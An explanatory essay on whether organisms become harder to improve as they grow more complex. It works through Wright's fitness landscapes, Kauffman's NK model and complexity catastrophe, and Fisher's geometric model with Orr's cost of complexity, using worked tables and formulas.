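# Evolvability and the Complexity Catastrophe: Do Organisms Become Harder to Improve as They Grow More Complex?

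## What it means for an organism to become harder to improve

Evolvability is a population's capacity to produce heritable variation that natural selection can use for adaptation. Evolutionary biologists disagree about whether organisms lose some of this capacity as they become more complex. Those who think they do point out that the parts of a complex organism depend on one another, so a change that helps one part will often damage another. *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (Wagner and Altenberg, 1996) opens with a 1988 remark by the biologist J. T. Bonner, who wondered "how complex organisms evolve at all" when they have so many genes, each with so many effects, and such a long development in which something can go wrong.

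Yet complex organisms did evolve, and they still do. Other biologists have therefore looked for features that let organisms escape the difficulty, or have doubted that it is as large as the theory implies. Writers on self-improving AI have drawn on the same debate to argue about whether each improvement to such a system makes the next one harder to find. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because "evolvable", "complex" and "harder to improve" each refer to several different quantities.

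### Mutation, selection and drift

An organism's genotype is the sequence of DNA (in some viruses, RNA) that it inherits. Its phenotype is the set of traits that develop from that sequence, such as bone length or petal colour. Genes are stretches of the sequence that affect those traits, and a gene can have several variants. Copying errors and chemical damage sometimes alter the sequence. These changes, called mutations, arise regardless of what the organism needs. A hot summer, for example, does not make mutations for heat tolerance more likely.

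Fitness is the expected reproductive success of an organism with a given genotype in a given environment. It is defined as expected rather than actual success because even a well-built animal can drown in a flood before it breeds. Natural selection is the tendency of fitter genotypes to become more common because their carriers leave more offspring. Genetic drift is change in a population's genetic make-up due to chance alone, and it matters most in small populations and for rare variants. A new mutation starts in one individual, so drift usually removes even a beneficial one. By a standard approximation, a mutation that raises fitness by 1% in a large population has about a 2% chance of spreading to everyone.

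In this debate, improving an organism means raising its fitness in its current environment, not making it cleverer or more elaborate. Tapeworms, for example, have no gut, and losing it may well have been an improvement for their ancestors.

### Two landscapes with three genes

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape, which assigns a fitness to every possible genotype and treats genotypes one mutation apart as neighbours. The famous version has hills and valleys. The philosopher of science Massimo Pigliucci describes a plainer one, also in Wright's paper, that shows combinations of gene variants as the corners of polyhedra, the largest with 32 corners.

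If an organism carries one copy of each of three genes, and each gene has an old variant (a, b or c) and a new one (A, B or C), there are eight possible genotypes, which fit on the corners of a cube. The two invented sets of fitness values below differ only for the genotypes ABc and AbC.

| Genotype | Fitness without epistasis | Fitness with epistasis |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Abc | 1.3 | 1.3 |
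| aBc | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| abC | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| ABc | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| AbC | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| aBC | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| ABC | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Epistasis means that a mutation's effect depends on which other gene variants are present. Without it, each new variant in the table adds a fixed amount to fitness (0.3 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.2 for C). A population that starts at abc can acquire the three variants in any of six orders, and every step raises fitness. Biologists call such a series of single, fitness-raising mutations an adaptive walk. A walk ends at a local peak, a genotype fitter than all its one-mutation neighbours. The landscape without epistasis has one peak, ABC, so every walk ends there.

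With epistasis, the outcome depends on which mutation comes first. The variant A still offers the largest immediate gain, from 1.0 to 1.3. But once A is in place, adding B lowers fitness to 1.2, adding C lowers it to 1.1, and reverting to a lowers it to 1.0. The walk therefore stops at 1.3, although ABC, with a fitness of 1.6, is only two mutations away. A population that acquires C first can go on to aBC and then to ABC. If each helpful mutation is equally likely to be the next to spread, a walk from abc gets stuck at Abc five times in twelve. Larger gains are more likely to survive drift, and if the chances are proportional to the gains, the walk gets stuck slightly more than half the time.

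The trap at Abc comes from a kind of epistasis in which, with A present, B and C are each harmful alone but beneficial together. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) reviews the proof that a landscape without neutral mutations (mutations that leave fitness unchanged) can have several peaks only if at least one pair of mutations reverse each other's effects in this way. But such pairs don't guarantee several peaks. With a very large number of genes, a landscape can have a single peak even when almost any pair of genes picked at random shows this reversal. Ruggedness, the degree to which epistasis gives a landscape many local peaks, is a property of the whole landscape, so showing that genes interact strongly does not by itself establish that evolution gets stuck.

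An adaptive walk is also a simplification. It assumes that mutations are rare enough for each one to spread or vanish before the next appears, and that mutations that lower fitness never spread. Wright doubted that populations behave like this. According to Srivastava and colleagues, he thought landscapes were so rugged that populations would need drift or migration to move from one peak to another. In the example, a small population at Abc could lose fitness by chance, pass through ABc, and climb from there to ABC. A change in the environment can also alter the landscape so that a population is no longer at a peak.

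Eight genotypes fit in a table, but each added gene with two variants doubles the number. A hundred such genes give about 10<sup>30</sup> genotypes, and a population at any moment occupies what Wright called "an infinitesimal portion of the field of possible gene combinations". No population can try them all. The genotypes it can reach depend on which ones lie one or two mutations away from those it already has.

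Epistasis, in which the value of a mutation depends on the rest of the genotype, is easy to confuse with pleiotropy, in which one mutation or gene affects several traits. Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues (2025), in *Evolvability*, give an example of pleiotropy from plant breeding. Breeders who try to raise both the protein and the oil content of soybeans tend to fail, because genetic changes that increase one tend to reduce the other. Each trait varies enough for breeders to improve it alone, so measuring the variation in only one would overstate how far the plant can improve.

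### What biologists measure as evolvability

In 1992 the quantitative geneticist David Houle proposed a measure of the usable genetic variation that a population currently has. It is a trait's additive genetic variance divided by the square of the trait's average value, which makes it comparable across traits and species. Additive genetic variance is the part of the differences among individuals that comes from the summed effects of their gene variants and so passes reliably to offspring. The measure equals the proportional change to expect per generation when a 1% increase in the trait raises fitness by 1%. In the values that Pélabon and colleagues tabulate, the median for lengths of body parts is 0.10% per generation, at which rate a length would take about 715 generations to double. For fertility the median is 2.28%, which gives a doubling time of about 30 generations.

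If complexity reduced evolvability in Houle's sense, a comparison across species should show it. Zijmers, Abson and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of additive genetic variation vary substantially between species*, compared 1,852 estimates from 172 species of plants and animals. The top quarter of species had at least nine times the evolvability of the bottom quarter. Neither genome size nor number of genes was significantly associated with evolvability. The only factor that was significant was body length in animals, with longer animals being more evolvable. These results are only weak evidence against the idea that complex organisms have run short of variation, because the uncertainty ranges were wide enough to include a sizeable effect in either direction, and the number of genes is a crude measure of complexity.

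Houle's measure describes the variation a population already has, which selection can use up. Over longer periods, improvement depends on the supply of new variation, so Wagner and Altenberg defined evolvability as the genome's ability to produce adaptive variants. They distinguished variation, the differences that exist among individuals, from variability, the propensity to vary. Variability is like solubility, which salt has even in a dry jar. Variability depends on how genetic changes translate into changes in traits, a relationship biologists call the genotype–phenotype map.

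Early experiments with computer programs showed that a good supply of useful variants is not automatic. Wagner and Altenberg recount that in 1959 R. M. Friedberg tried to evolve working programs by mutating their code and keeping the best. The mutations effectively randomised what the programs did, so selection had nothing to build on. John Koza succeeded in 1992 with programs structured as branching trees, which exchanged whole branches. Both experiments had variation and selection, but they differed in how a change in the code affected the program's behaviour.

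The supply of adaptive variants is hard to measure because whether a variant is adaptive depends on circumstances that may not have arisen yet. In *Robustness and evolvability* (2008), Andreas Wagner (not the Wagner of the 1996 paper) used a definition of evolvability that a computer can calculate. A genotype's evolvability is the number of different phenotypes within one mutation of it, and a phenotype's evolvability is the number of different phenotypes within one mutation of any genotype that produces it. He worked with RNA molecules 30 units long, taking the folded shape as the phenotype. Each unit can change into three others, so every sequence has 90 neighbours, and its evolvability is the number of new shapes they fold into. The count for a phenotype can be far larger than the count for any one of its genotypes, because it includes the neighbours of every genotype in the phenotype's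 neutral network. The measure counts useless new shapes the same as useful ones.

By this kind of count, complexity can even be an advantage. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* (2017) studied computer programs that mutate and whose traits are the logic functions they can compute. Programs with more complex phenotypes could reach more different phenotypes through a single mutation, with a correlation of 0.83. To check whether this was only because complex programs have more functions to lose, the researchers repeated the count with only phenotypes that had at least one function the original lacked, as a share of all such phenotypes. The correlation barely changed. However, a new function is not necessarily an improvement, and these programs are far simpler than any cell.

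In the three-gene example, the measures give very different results if every individual in the population is Abc and each genotype has its own phenotype. Evolvability in Houle's sense is zero on both landscapes because the individuals are all the same. Andreas Wagner's count is three on both, one for each neighbour. But two of the three possible mutations are improvements without epistasis, and none is with it. Evolvability differs between the landscapes only under Wagner and Altenberg's definition, which is the closest to what most of the dispute is about.

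### What counts as complexity

Biologists also count complexity in at least five ways, and each of the main arguments concerns one of them:

- The number of interacting genes. Stuart Kauffman's complexity catastrophe, a result about artificial landscapes with adjustable epistasis, is a claim about this number.
- The number of traits under selection. H. Allen Orr's cost of complexity is a slowdown in adaptation as this number grows, when every mutation affects every trait.
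- The length of the genome. A longer sequence suffers more copying errors per generation, and beyond an error threshold selection can no longer maintain the fittest version.
- The number of parts that depend on other parts. Generative entrenchment is the resistance of a part to change because many later-developing parts depend on it.
- The number of kinds of parts, such as cell types. This is a natural count for anyone who asks whether evolution has slowed over the history of life.

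These counts don't have to rise together. An onion's genome is about five times as long as a human's, but an onion has far fewer kinds of cell. A centipede has many legs but few kinds of leg. The two organisms in the table have the same number of genes and could have genomes of the same length, but only one of them can get stuck. We therefore can't apply an argument that long genomes are fragile to animals with many cell types until someone shows that genome length and the number of cell types rise together.

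### Slower progress and worse end points

"Harder to improve" can mean that a smaller share of mutations help, that each helpful mutation helps less, or that adaptation stops at a lower fitness. The first two slow adaptation down. When helpful mutations are rare enough to spread one at a time, the speed of adaptation is roughly the number of new mutations per generation, times the share that help, times the chance that a helpful one survives drift, times the gain it brings. Halving the share that help therefore halves the speed, but halving the gain from each cuts the speed to about a quarter, because a mutation with half the benefit also has about half the chance of surviving drift.

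Neither kind of slowdown is evidence about complexity unless the simple and complex organisms being compared are equally far from their best attainable states. Any organism close to a fitness peak has few improvements left, however simple it is. Gains can also shrink as a single trait approaches a physical limit. Pélabon and colleagues discuss an experiment in which zebrafish responded very differently to selection for greater heat tolerance than to selection for less, possibly because of biochemical limits at high temperatures. Nobody knows what the best attainable state is for organisms in nature.

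Adaptation can reach a worse end point without being slower at the start. At abc, both landscapes in the table offer the same three helpful mutations with the same gains, so a biologist who measured only those would find the two organisms equally easy to improve. But the final fitness is always 1.6 without epistasis, and averages 1.475 with it, assuming equal chances at each step. More time does not help a population at the lower peak if it can take only single uphill steps. That peak has a fitness of 1.3, only slightly above the average of 1.225 for all eight genotypes on the landscape.

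## Kauffman's complexity catastrophe on rugged fitness landscapes

The population trapped at Abc in the three-gene example ends up barely fitter than an average genotype. In the late 1980s the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argued that complex organisms face the same problem, because the peaks that adaptive walks reach fall toward the average fitness of all genotypes as the number of interacting genes grows. He called this the complexity catastrophe, a name made familiar by his 1993 book *The Origins of Order*. Complexity here means the number of genes that alter one another's effect on fitness, and the claim is mainly about the level of fitness at which adaptation stops.

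### The NK model

Nobody can measure the fitness of every genotype of a whole organism, so Kauffman and his colleagues generated artificial landscapes by computer. Kauffman and Weinberger (1989) describe the method in *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes*. A genotype has N genes, each with two variants, 0 and 1. Each gene contributes an amount between 0 and 1 to fitness, depending on its own variant and those of K other genes. These K+1 genes can have 2<sup>K+1</sup> combinations of variants, and the computer draws a separate random contribution for each. The genotype's fitness is the average of the N contributions.

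K can be anything from 0, where no gene affects another's contribution, to N − 1, where every contribution depends on every gene. Kauffman and Weinberger illustrate the second case with three genes (N = 3, K = 2):

| Genotype | Gene 1 contributes | Gene 2 contributes | Gene 3 contributes | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| 010 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.43 |
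| 011 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.83 |
| 101 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| 110 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| 111 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

A mutation in gene 1 that turns 000 into 100 raises all three genes' contributions, and fitness increases from 0.47 to 0.83. The same mutation in 001 raises gene 1's own contribution from 0.1 to 0.7 but lowers gene 2's from 0.5 to 0.2 and gene 3's from 0.9 to 0.3, so fitness falls. The landscape has two peaks, 100 and 111, and a population at 110 can climb to either.

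The model uses random numbers because the real effects of interactions among genes are unknown. Kauffman and Weinberger assume that these interactions are so intricate that random draws capture their statistical character, an approach they took from physicists' models of disordered magnets. So the model can at best describe what landscapes with a given amount of epistasis are typically like, and can't predict anything about a particular gene.

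### From one peak to very many

When K = 0, there is no epistasis, so every walk reaches the single peak. A walk from a random genotype takes N/2 steps on average, because about half the genes start with the worse variant. The better of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so the peak has a fitness of about 0.67, compared with an average of 0.5 across all genotypes.

When K = N − 1, a single mutation redraws all N contributions, so a genotype's fitness is independent of its neighbours' fitness. A genotype is a peak if it is fitter than all N of its neighbours. Each of these N + 1 genotypes is equally likely to be the fittest, so the chance of a peak is 1/(N + 1). With 2<sup>N</sup> genotypes, the expected number of peaks is 2<sup>N</sup>/(N + 1), or about 10<sup>28</sup> for 100 genes.

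Adaptive walks on such a landscape are short. A fitter neighbour ranks, on average, halfway between the present genotype and the best one, so each step roughly halves the number of neighbours that are fitter still. Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, used this to derive an upper limit of about log<sub>2</sub> N steps. The true average is closer to the natural logarithm of N, because a single step can by chance skip most of the remaining ranks. In Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations with 96 genes, walks averaged 48.8 steps without interactions and 5.1 steps when every gene interacted with every other.

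A population can also reach very few of the peaks. Kauffman and Levin calculated that, for proteins 64 amino acids long on an uncorrelated landscape, walks from the worst sequence could end at no more than about 10<sup>15</sup> of the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> peaks.

### Why the reachable peaks sink toward the average

A landscape with many peaks could still have high ones. To show that the peaks are low, Kauffman and Levin considered how their height changes as N grows. In their version of the uncorrelated landscape, each genotype is assigned a random string of N zeros and ones, and its fitness is the share of ones, which averages 0.5. A walk continues as long as the current genotype is expected to have at least one fitter neighbour. Each genotype has N neighbours, so the walk typically stops once fewer than one genotype in N is fitter.

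With N = 100, about 1.8% of genotypes have a fitness above 0.6, so a genotype at 0.6 has nearly two fitter neighbours on average. With N = 1,000, each genotype has ten times as many neighbours, but fewer than one genotype in a billion exceeds 0.6, a share more than a hundred million times smaller. The expected number of fitter neighbours is then about one ten-millionth. Walks stop near 0.62 when N = 100 and near 0.55 when N = 1,000.

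The cause is the central limit theorem: the average of many independent random quantities seldom strays far from its expected value. As genes are added, genotypes well above average become rare much faster than the number of neighbours grows. Kauffman and Levin called the result very general, but they stated two conditions. Fitness has to be normalised, so that it stays on the same scale however many genes there are, and the upper tail of the fitness distribution has to thin out faster than the neighbours multiply. They also wrote that suitably correlated landscapes can escape the result. (The same paper describes a second limit, in which mutation overwhelms selection in large genomes.)

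### Long jumps and doubling waits

Kauffman and Levin thought that most real landscapes are correlated, meaning that neighbours have similar fitness. They argued that their result should still hold on these landscapes for mutations that change a great deal at once, because such long jumps land too far away for the fitness of the starting point to predict the fitness of the landing point. Deleting a single DNA base is one such mutation, because it shifts the reading of everything after it and so changes almost every later amino acid in the protein.

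When a population moves by long jumps, each mutant is in effect a random draw from the whole landscape. If the current genotype is fitter than seven-eighths of all genotypes, one jump in eight finds a better one. On average, the better genotype ranks halfway between the current one and the top, so it is fitter than fifteen-sixteenths of all genotypes, and the next improvement takes sixteen jumps. The wait doubles with each improvement, so ten improvements take roughly a thousand generations and twenty take about a million. When Kauffman and Levin tried long jumps on the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, the number of improvements did grow with the logarithm of time, though about a fifth more slowly than the formula predicts.

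This slowdown affects simple and complex genotypes alike, because the calculation uses only their fitness ranks. Complexity reduces the fitness gained by moving up the ranking, because the fitnesses of genotypes with many genes cluster tightly around the average.

Kauffman and Levin tested the prediction on model genetic networks in which two genes control whether each gene is on or off. Fitness was the share of genes whose activity matched a target pattern. In every generation, the researchers rewired half the connections in 19 of 20 copies of a network and then copied the best of the 20. After 100 generations, the average fitness over ten runs was 0.88 for networks of 20 genes, 0.766 for 50 genes and 0.669 for 100 genes, where chance alone would give about 0.5. The printed value of 0.448 for 50 genes at generation 50 looks like a misprint, since the same runs had already averaged 0.724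 at generation 20 and the procedure never discarded the best network.

The network results confirm that larger systems are less fit after a fixed time, but not that they end on lower peaks, because a population that can jump anywhere can't get stuck on a peak.

### The fall depends on the number of partners

Kauffman and Levin's argument covers the extreme case, in which each gene added to the genotype interacts with all the others. To separate the effect of more genes from the effect of more interactions, Kauffman and Weinberger ran walks on 100 landscapes for each of many combinations of N and K. These are the average fitnesses at which the walks stopped when each gene's partners were its nearest neighbours on the chromosome:

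| K | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 24 | N = 48 | N = 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 16 | – | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 24 | – | – | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 48 | – | – | – | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 96 | – | – | – | – | 0.58 |

The last figure in each column is for landscapes where every gene depends on all the others. These figures fall from 0.66 to 0.58 as N grows, which is the catastrophe. But along any row, where K is fixed, a twelvefold increase in the number of genes does not lower the figures. Choosing the genes that each gene depends on at random, instead of from its nearest neighbours, made little difference.

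For large K, a standard approximation puts the height of a typical peak at

mean + s.d. × √(2 ln(K + 1) / (K + 1)),

where the mean and the standard deviation (s.d.) are those of a single gene's contribution. Altenberg (1997), in *NK Fitness Landscapes*, lists it among the main results on the model. N does not appear in it. Durrett and Limic (2003), in *Rigorous Results for the NK Model*, give a short argument for its form. Suppose the genes fall into separate blocks of K + 1, and genes interact only within their block. The sum of the contributions in a block then varies with a standard deviation of √(K + 1) times that of one gene. At a peak, each block is about the best of K + 1 random draws, and the best of n draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying the two and dividing by the K + 1 genes in the block gives the formula. A larger genotype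 just has more blocks.

Numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289. With these values, the formula gives a peak fitness of about 0.71 for K = 7, 0.59 for K = 99 and 0.53 for K = 999. It overestimates peak fitness when K is small (the simulated value for eight fully interacting genes is 0.66), but it comes within 0.01 of the simulated value for 96 genes. Durrett and Limic also proved that, for any fixed K, the summed fitness of both a typical peak and the highest peak grows in proportion to N, so the average per gene approaches a constant.

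The table also shows that epistasis can raise peaks, which are higher when each gene has two or four partners than when it has none. Solow, Burnetas and colleagues (2000), in *On the Expected Performance of Systems with Complex Interactions Among Components*, explain this as a trade-off. With more partners, each gene has more possible contributions, which improves the chance of finding one close to 1. But more partners also mean more conflicts, since a variant that suits one gene may reduce the contributions of several others. The wider choice outweighs the conflicts up to a K of about 8.

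The catastrophe therefore depends on K, the number of other genes that each gene interacts with. An organism can acquire ten times as many genes without any loss if K stays small.

### What the averaging hides

The model divides total fitness by N, which causes much of the apparent decline. When all genes interact, the formula predicts that a typical peak will be 0.09 above the mean for 100 genes and 0.03 above it for 1,000. Without the division, the gains are about 9 and 34. The same reversal occurs in Kauffman and Levin's networks. The networks of 20, 50 and 100 genes matched roughly 8, 13 and 17 more genes than expected by chance, so the largest network had the largest total gain despite having the lowest score.

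The peaks also rank high among all genotypes. A peak on an uncorrelated landscape is the best of N + 1 genotypes, so it is typically in the top hundredth of all genotypes when N is 100 and the top thousandth when N is 1,000. Kauffman and Levin say that attainable genotypes become more typical as complexity grows, which is true of their fitness values but not of their ranks.

Interactions between genes still reduce the gain from selection when fitness contributions are added instead of averaged. A thousand genes that did not interact would reach a summed gain of about 167, five times as much as a thousand fully interacting ones. Selection compares members of one population, which all have the same N, so biology gives no reason to prefer adding or averaging when comparing a worm with a whale. The objection refutes the idea that selection achieves almost nothing in a complex organism, but not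 the claim that it achieves less per gene when every gene depends on many others.

The fitness of the best genotype on the landscape does not decline as complexity increases. Kauffman and Weinberger suspected this from simulations, and Chen and Tang (2025), in *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*, proved it for fitness contributions drawn from a normal distribution and a K that grows in proportion to N. Under these conditions, the highest peak lies about 1.18 standard deviations above the mean per gene, whatever the proportion, compared with 0.56 without interactions. Heavy epistasis therefore roughly doubles the height of the highest peak above the mean, but an adaptive walk with 1,000 fully interacting genes climbs only a tenth of the way from the mean to that peak.

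Chen and Tang also proved that the number of nearly-best genotypes grows exponentially with N, and that they include an exponentially large set in which any two differ at about half their genes. Close to the maximum, a population can't move from one of these to another while staying nearly as fit unless it changes about half its genes in one generation, which no real population does. At a lower level of fitness, paths made of smaller changes do exist if K is a small enough fraction of N. These landscapes therefore have many good genotypes, but populations can't reach them.

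### Relaxing the assumptions

Solow, Burnetas and colleagues (1999) went further in *Understanding and Attenuating the Complexity Catastrophe in Kauffman's NK Model*, arguing that the catastrophe results from the model's mathematical assumptions, not from evolution. Using analysis and simulations, they found that relaxing any one of those assumptions weakens the catastrophe, so evolution could produce fit genomes even with a great deal of epistasis. As their later paper makes explicit, the NK model allows only two variants per gene, gives every gene the same number of partners, chooses the partners by a fixed pattern, and takes a plain average of the genes' contributions. The general model in that paper lets all four vary.

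The assumption that fitness is a plain average of the contributions is the easiest to test by hand. The later paper mentions a modified model that overcomes the catastrophe by weighting some contributions more than others. Suppose 1,000 genes all interact, but only ten of the contributions count toward fitness. An average of ten numbers varies far more than an average of a thousand, so the best of 1,001 genotypes now has a fitness of about 0.8 instead of 0.53. The catastrophe requires many contributions of similar importance. If an organism's reproductive success in a given environment depends mostly on a few functions, the effect is much weaker, even if hundreds of genes affect each function.

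Chanda and Yayavaram (2021), in *Overcoming Complexity Catastrophe*, kept the landscape model but changed the search method. They used 10,000 landscapes with N = 20. With ordinary one-step walks, the fitness reached fell by about 8% as K rose from 3 to 19. They then divided the 20 genes into groups and accepted any mutation that raised the total contribution of its own group, even if overall fitness dropped. With this rule, the fall was about 1%. However, their program records the fittest genotype it visits and reports it as the result. A population that has lost fitness has no such record to return to, so the result is more useful to engineers and managers than to biologists.

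A 1995 simulation by Aviv Bergman and colleagues, which Altenberg summarises, matches nature more closely. It replaced the single walking genotype with a population spread along a line, whose members mated and dispersed over limited distances. The more rugged the landscape, the more the population gained from being subdivided, much as Wright had proposed. Recombination, the reshuffling of parents' genes in their offspring, made little difference on very rugged landscapes.

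Altenberg dropped a different assumption, that the pattern of interactions is random. He grew genomes one gene at a time and kept a new gene only if it raised fitness. The resulting peaks were several standard deviations higher than usual for NK landscapes with the same pattern of interactions. Real genomes also grew under selection, so a landscape with randomly chosen interactions may represent them poorly.

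### How many partners real genes have

Kauffman and Weinberger tried to estimate K for the part of an antibody that binds to its target. During an infection, the immune system mutates antibody genes and multiplies the cells whose antibodies bind best, which amounts to a rapid adaptive walk. The binding region has about 112 amino acids, and the walks typically take six to eight steps, starting from antibodies already among the best 1 in 100,000. On an uncorrelated landscape, such an antibody would have a 98% chance of being fitter than all its neighbours, and therefore unable to improve. Since antibodies do improve, their landscape must be correlated.

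The model produced walks of the right length when K was about 40. It then predicted that 1–2% of the mutants of an early antibody would bind better. The closest data came from a bacterial protein that binds DNA, in which about 1% of single changes strengthened the binding. The agreement is encouraging but limited evidence, because the researchers chose K to fit the length of the walks and the data came from a different protein.

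A K of 40 would put antibodies well past the range where interactions help. But the catastrophe depends on whether K rises as organisms acquire more parts, and we can't tell that from a figure for one short stretch of protein. Kauffman held that few molecules directly control any one gene, but K could still rise, because genes with few direct controls can affect one another's value through long chains of effects or by contributing to the same trait.

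### Kauffman's own conclusion

Kauffman and Levin reasoned that if selection cannot move complex systems far from the typical properties of their kind, biologists should study those properties. Any order that such systems have without selection may persist in organisms "not because selection has achieved it, but because selection is unable to avoid it". Kauffman did not conclude that complex organisms cannot evolve.

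He meant the order in genetic networks. In Kauffman (1991), *The Sciences of Complexity and "Origins of Order"*, he describes networks with random wiring and random rules for switching genes on and off. If only two genes control each gene, the network settles into a small number of stable, repeating patterns of activity, which Kauffman interprets as cell types. He calls this "order for free". In his simulations the number of patterns grew with the square root of the number of genes, which gave about 370 for a human with 100,000 genes, near the 250 or so cell types that biologists then counted. Geneticists have since lowered their estimate of human protein-coding genes to about 20,000, for which the same rule gives about 165, so the agreement is looser than it seemed.

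The inference also assumes that selection cannot get far enough from the average to avoid typical properties, which is the part of the argument that has held up least well. On NK landscapes, selection can get well away from the average when each gene interacts with few others. Spontaneous order could still be the raw material that selection starts from, a weaker claim that is easier to believe.

By 1991 Kauffman was putting more weight on how mutations affect the behaviour of gene networks. Almost any mutation drastically changes the behaviour of a network with many inputs per gene, so useful changes cannot accumulate, whereas networks with few inputs can improve by small steps. He noted that ordinary computer programs cannot evolve by small steps, as Friedberg had found, and concluded that selection must have produced the kinds of system that can adapt.

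## Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity

A population in Kauffman's model stops improving when it reaches a local peak. In an older model, which the geneticist Ronald Fisher sketched in a 1930 book, there is a single best phenotype and a population can always get closer to it. Complexity, meaning the number of traits under selection, slows its approach. The geneticist H. Allen Orr derived his cost of complexity from this model in 2000, arguing that the rate of adaptation falls at least in inverse proportion to the number of traits.

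### An organism as a point in trait space

Fisher thought that most adaptations fit an organism to its surroundings in many respects at once, so simple examples such as the giraffe's long neck were misleading. A vertebrate eye, for example, needs a clear lens of the right curvature at the right distance from the retina. His model represents an organism with n traits as a point in n-dimensional space, with one axis for each trait. Another point, the optimum, has the best value of every trait. Fitness falls as the distance z between the two points grows. Biologists often calculate fitness as e<sup>−z²/2</sup>, which is 1 at the optimum and 0.88 at z = 0.5.

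A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction. Almost every direction changes every trait at least slightly, so the model assumes an extreme form of pleiotropy. *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics* (Tenaillon, 2014) defines n as the number of statistically independent traits exposed to selection in a given environment. The lengths of the left and right legs nearly always change together, so they count as roughly one trait, and counting an animal's body parts would not give its n.

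### Why most directions lead away from the optimum

Each mutation is a step with one part along the line to the optimum and another at right angles to it. The sideways part always increases the distance to the optimum, so a mutation helps only if its forward part is large enough to compensate. By Pythagoras' theorem, the forward part must exceed r²/2z. For a mutation with r = 0.2z, the threshold is 0.02z, however many traits there are.

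The forward part typically gets smaller as n grows, because a step of fixed length is spread over more directions. It averages zero and has a standard deviation of r/√n. For r = 0.2z, that is 0.063z with 10 traits, 0.02z with 100 and 0.01z with 400. To be beneficial, a mutation needs a forward part more than one standard deviation above average in an organism with 100 traits, and more than two in one with 400.

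When there are ten or more traits, the forward part closely follows a bell curve, which leads to Fisher's formula:

chance that a mutation helps = 1 − Φ(r√n / 2z)

Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below x. When r = 0.2z, the chance that a random mutation is beneficial is about 0.38 with 10 traits, 0.16 with 100, 0.02 with 400 and 0.0008 with 1,000.

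*Properties of selected mutations and genotypic landscapes under Fisher's Geometric Model* (2014) showed in simulations that successful mutations point toward the optimum when there are few traits and nearly at right angles to that direction when there are many. With 100 traits and mutations one-fifth as large as the distance to the optimum (r = 0.2z), a helpful mutation points about 81 degrees away from the optimum on average. Such a mutation improves the organism overall but makes many individual traits slightly worse.

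The formula also predicts that helpful mutations are more common far from the optimum, where z is large. Tenaillon describes supporting experiments on viruses that infect bacteria, in which up to 20% of mutations helped the least fit strains and researchers detected no helpful ones in the fittest. These results don't show how the number of traits affects the share of helpful mutations.

### Kimura's correction

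Fisher's formula approaches one half as r approaches zero, so nearly half of very small mutations help. Fisher concluded that complex organisms adapt through many tiny changes. In 1983 the geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out that Fisher had overlooked drift, which removes nearly all of the smallest helpful mutations.

In an organism with 100 traits, a mutation of size 0.02z has a 46% chance of helping, and one of size 0.2z has a 16% chance. But when the larger mutation helps, it is about seven times as likely to spread, so it is 2.4 times as likely to both help and spread. At 0.6z, only about one mutation in a thousand helps, and the larger gains don't make up for how rare these mutations are. Mutations of intermediate size therefore contribute most to adaptation.

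### Orr's three costs

Orr asked how fast a population approaches the optimum. He treated the approach as an adaptive walk, so harmful mutations never spread. The blogger arzwa (2021) sets out the calculation in *Fisher's geometric model and the cost of complexity*. As before, the speed is the number of mutations multiplied by the chance that a mutation helps, the chance that a helpful mutation spreads, and the gain, which is measured here as distance.

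The number of mutations does not depend on n in this model, but the other three factors all fall as n grows. Fisher's formula gives the chance of helping. The chance of spreading is proportional to the distance a helpful mutation gains, and that distance shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, because the forward part of a step does. The distance gained by the mutations that do spread also shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Multiplying the two gives 1/n, even before the decline in the chance of helping. The full result is

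distance gained per new mutation ≈ (2r²z/n) × M(r√n / 2z),

where M is a function that starts at ½ and falls toward zero as the quantity in brackets grows. The table applies the calculation to mutations with r = 0.2z in a population at z = 0.5.

| Traits | Chance that a mutation helps | Chance that a helpful one spreads | Share of remaining distance gained when one spreads | Speed compared with 10 traits |
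|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 2.2% | 7.1% | 1 |
| 100 | 16% | 0.53% | 1.8% | 1/39 |
| 400 | 2.3% | 0.19% | 0.68% | about 1/2,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.08% | 0.09% | 0.32% | about 1/270,000 |

Going from 10 traits to 100 slows adaptation 39-fold. The 1/n factor accounts for a tenfold slowdown, and a fall in M accounts for the rest. The rate of adaptation falls roughly as 1/n only when mutations are very small compared with z/√n.

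Complex organisms could not avoid the cost of complexity by having smaller mutations. The mutation size that gives the fastest adaptation is about 1.9z/√n, or 0.19z for 100 traits and 0.06z for 1,000. If every organism had mutations of its best size, the speed of adaptation would fall in proportion to 1/n², because the steps would be shorter.

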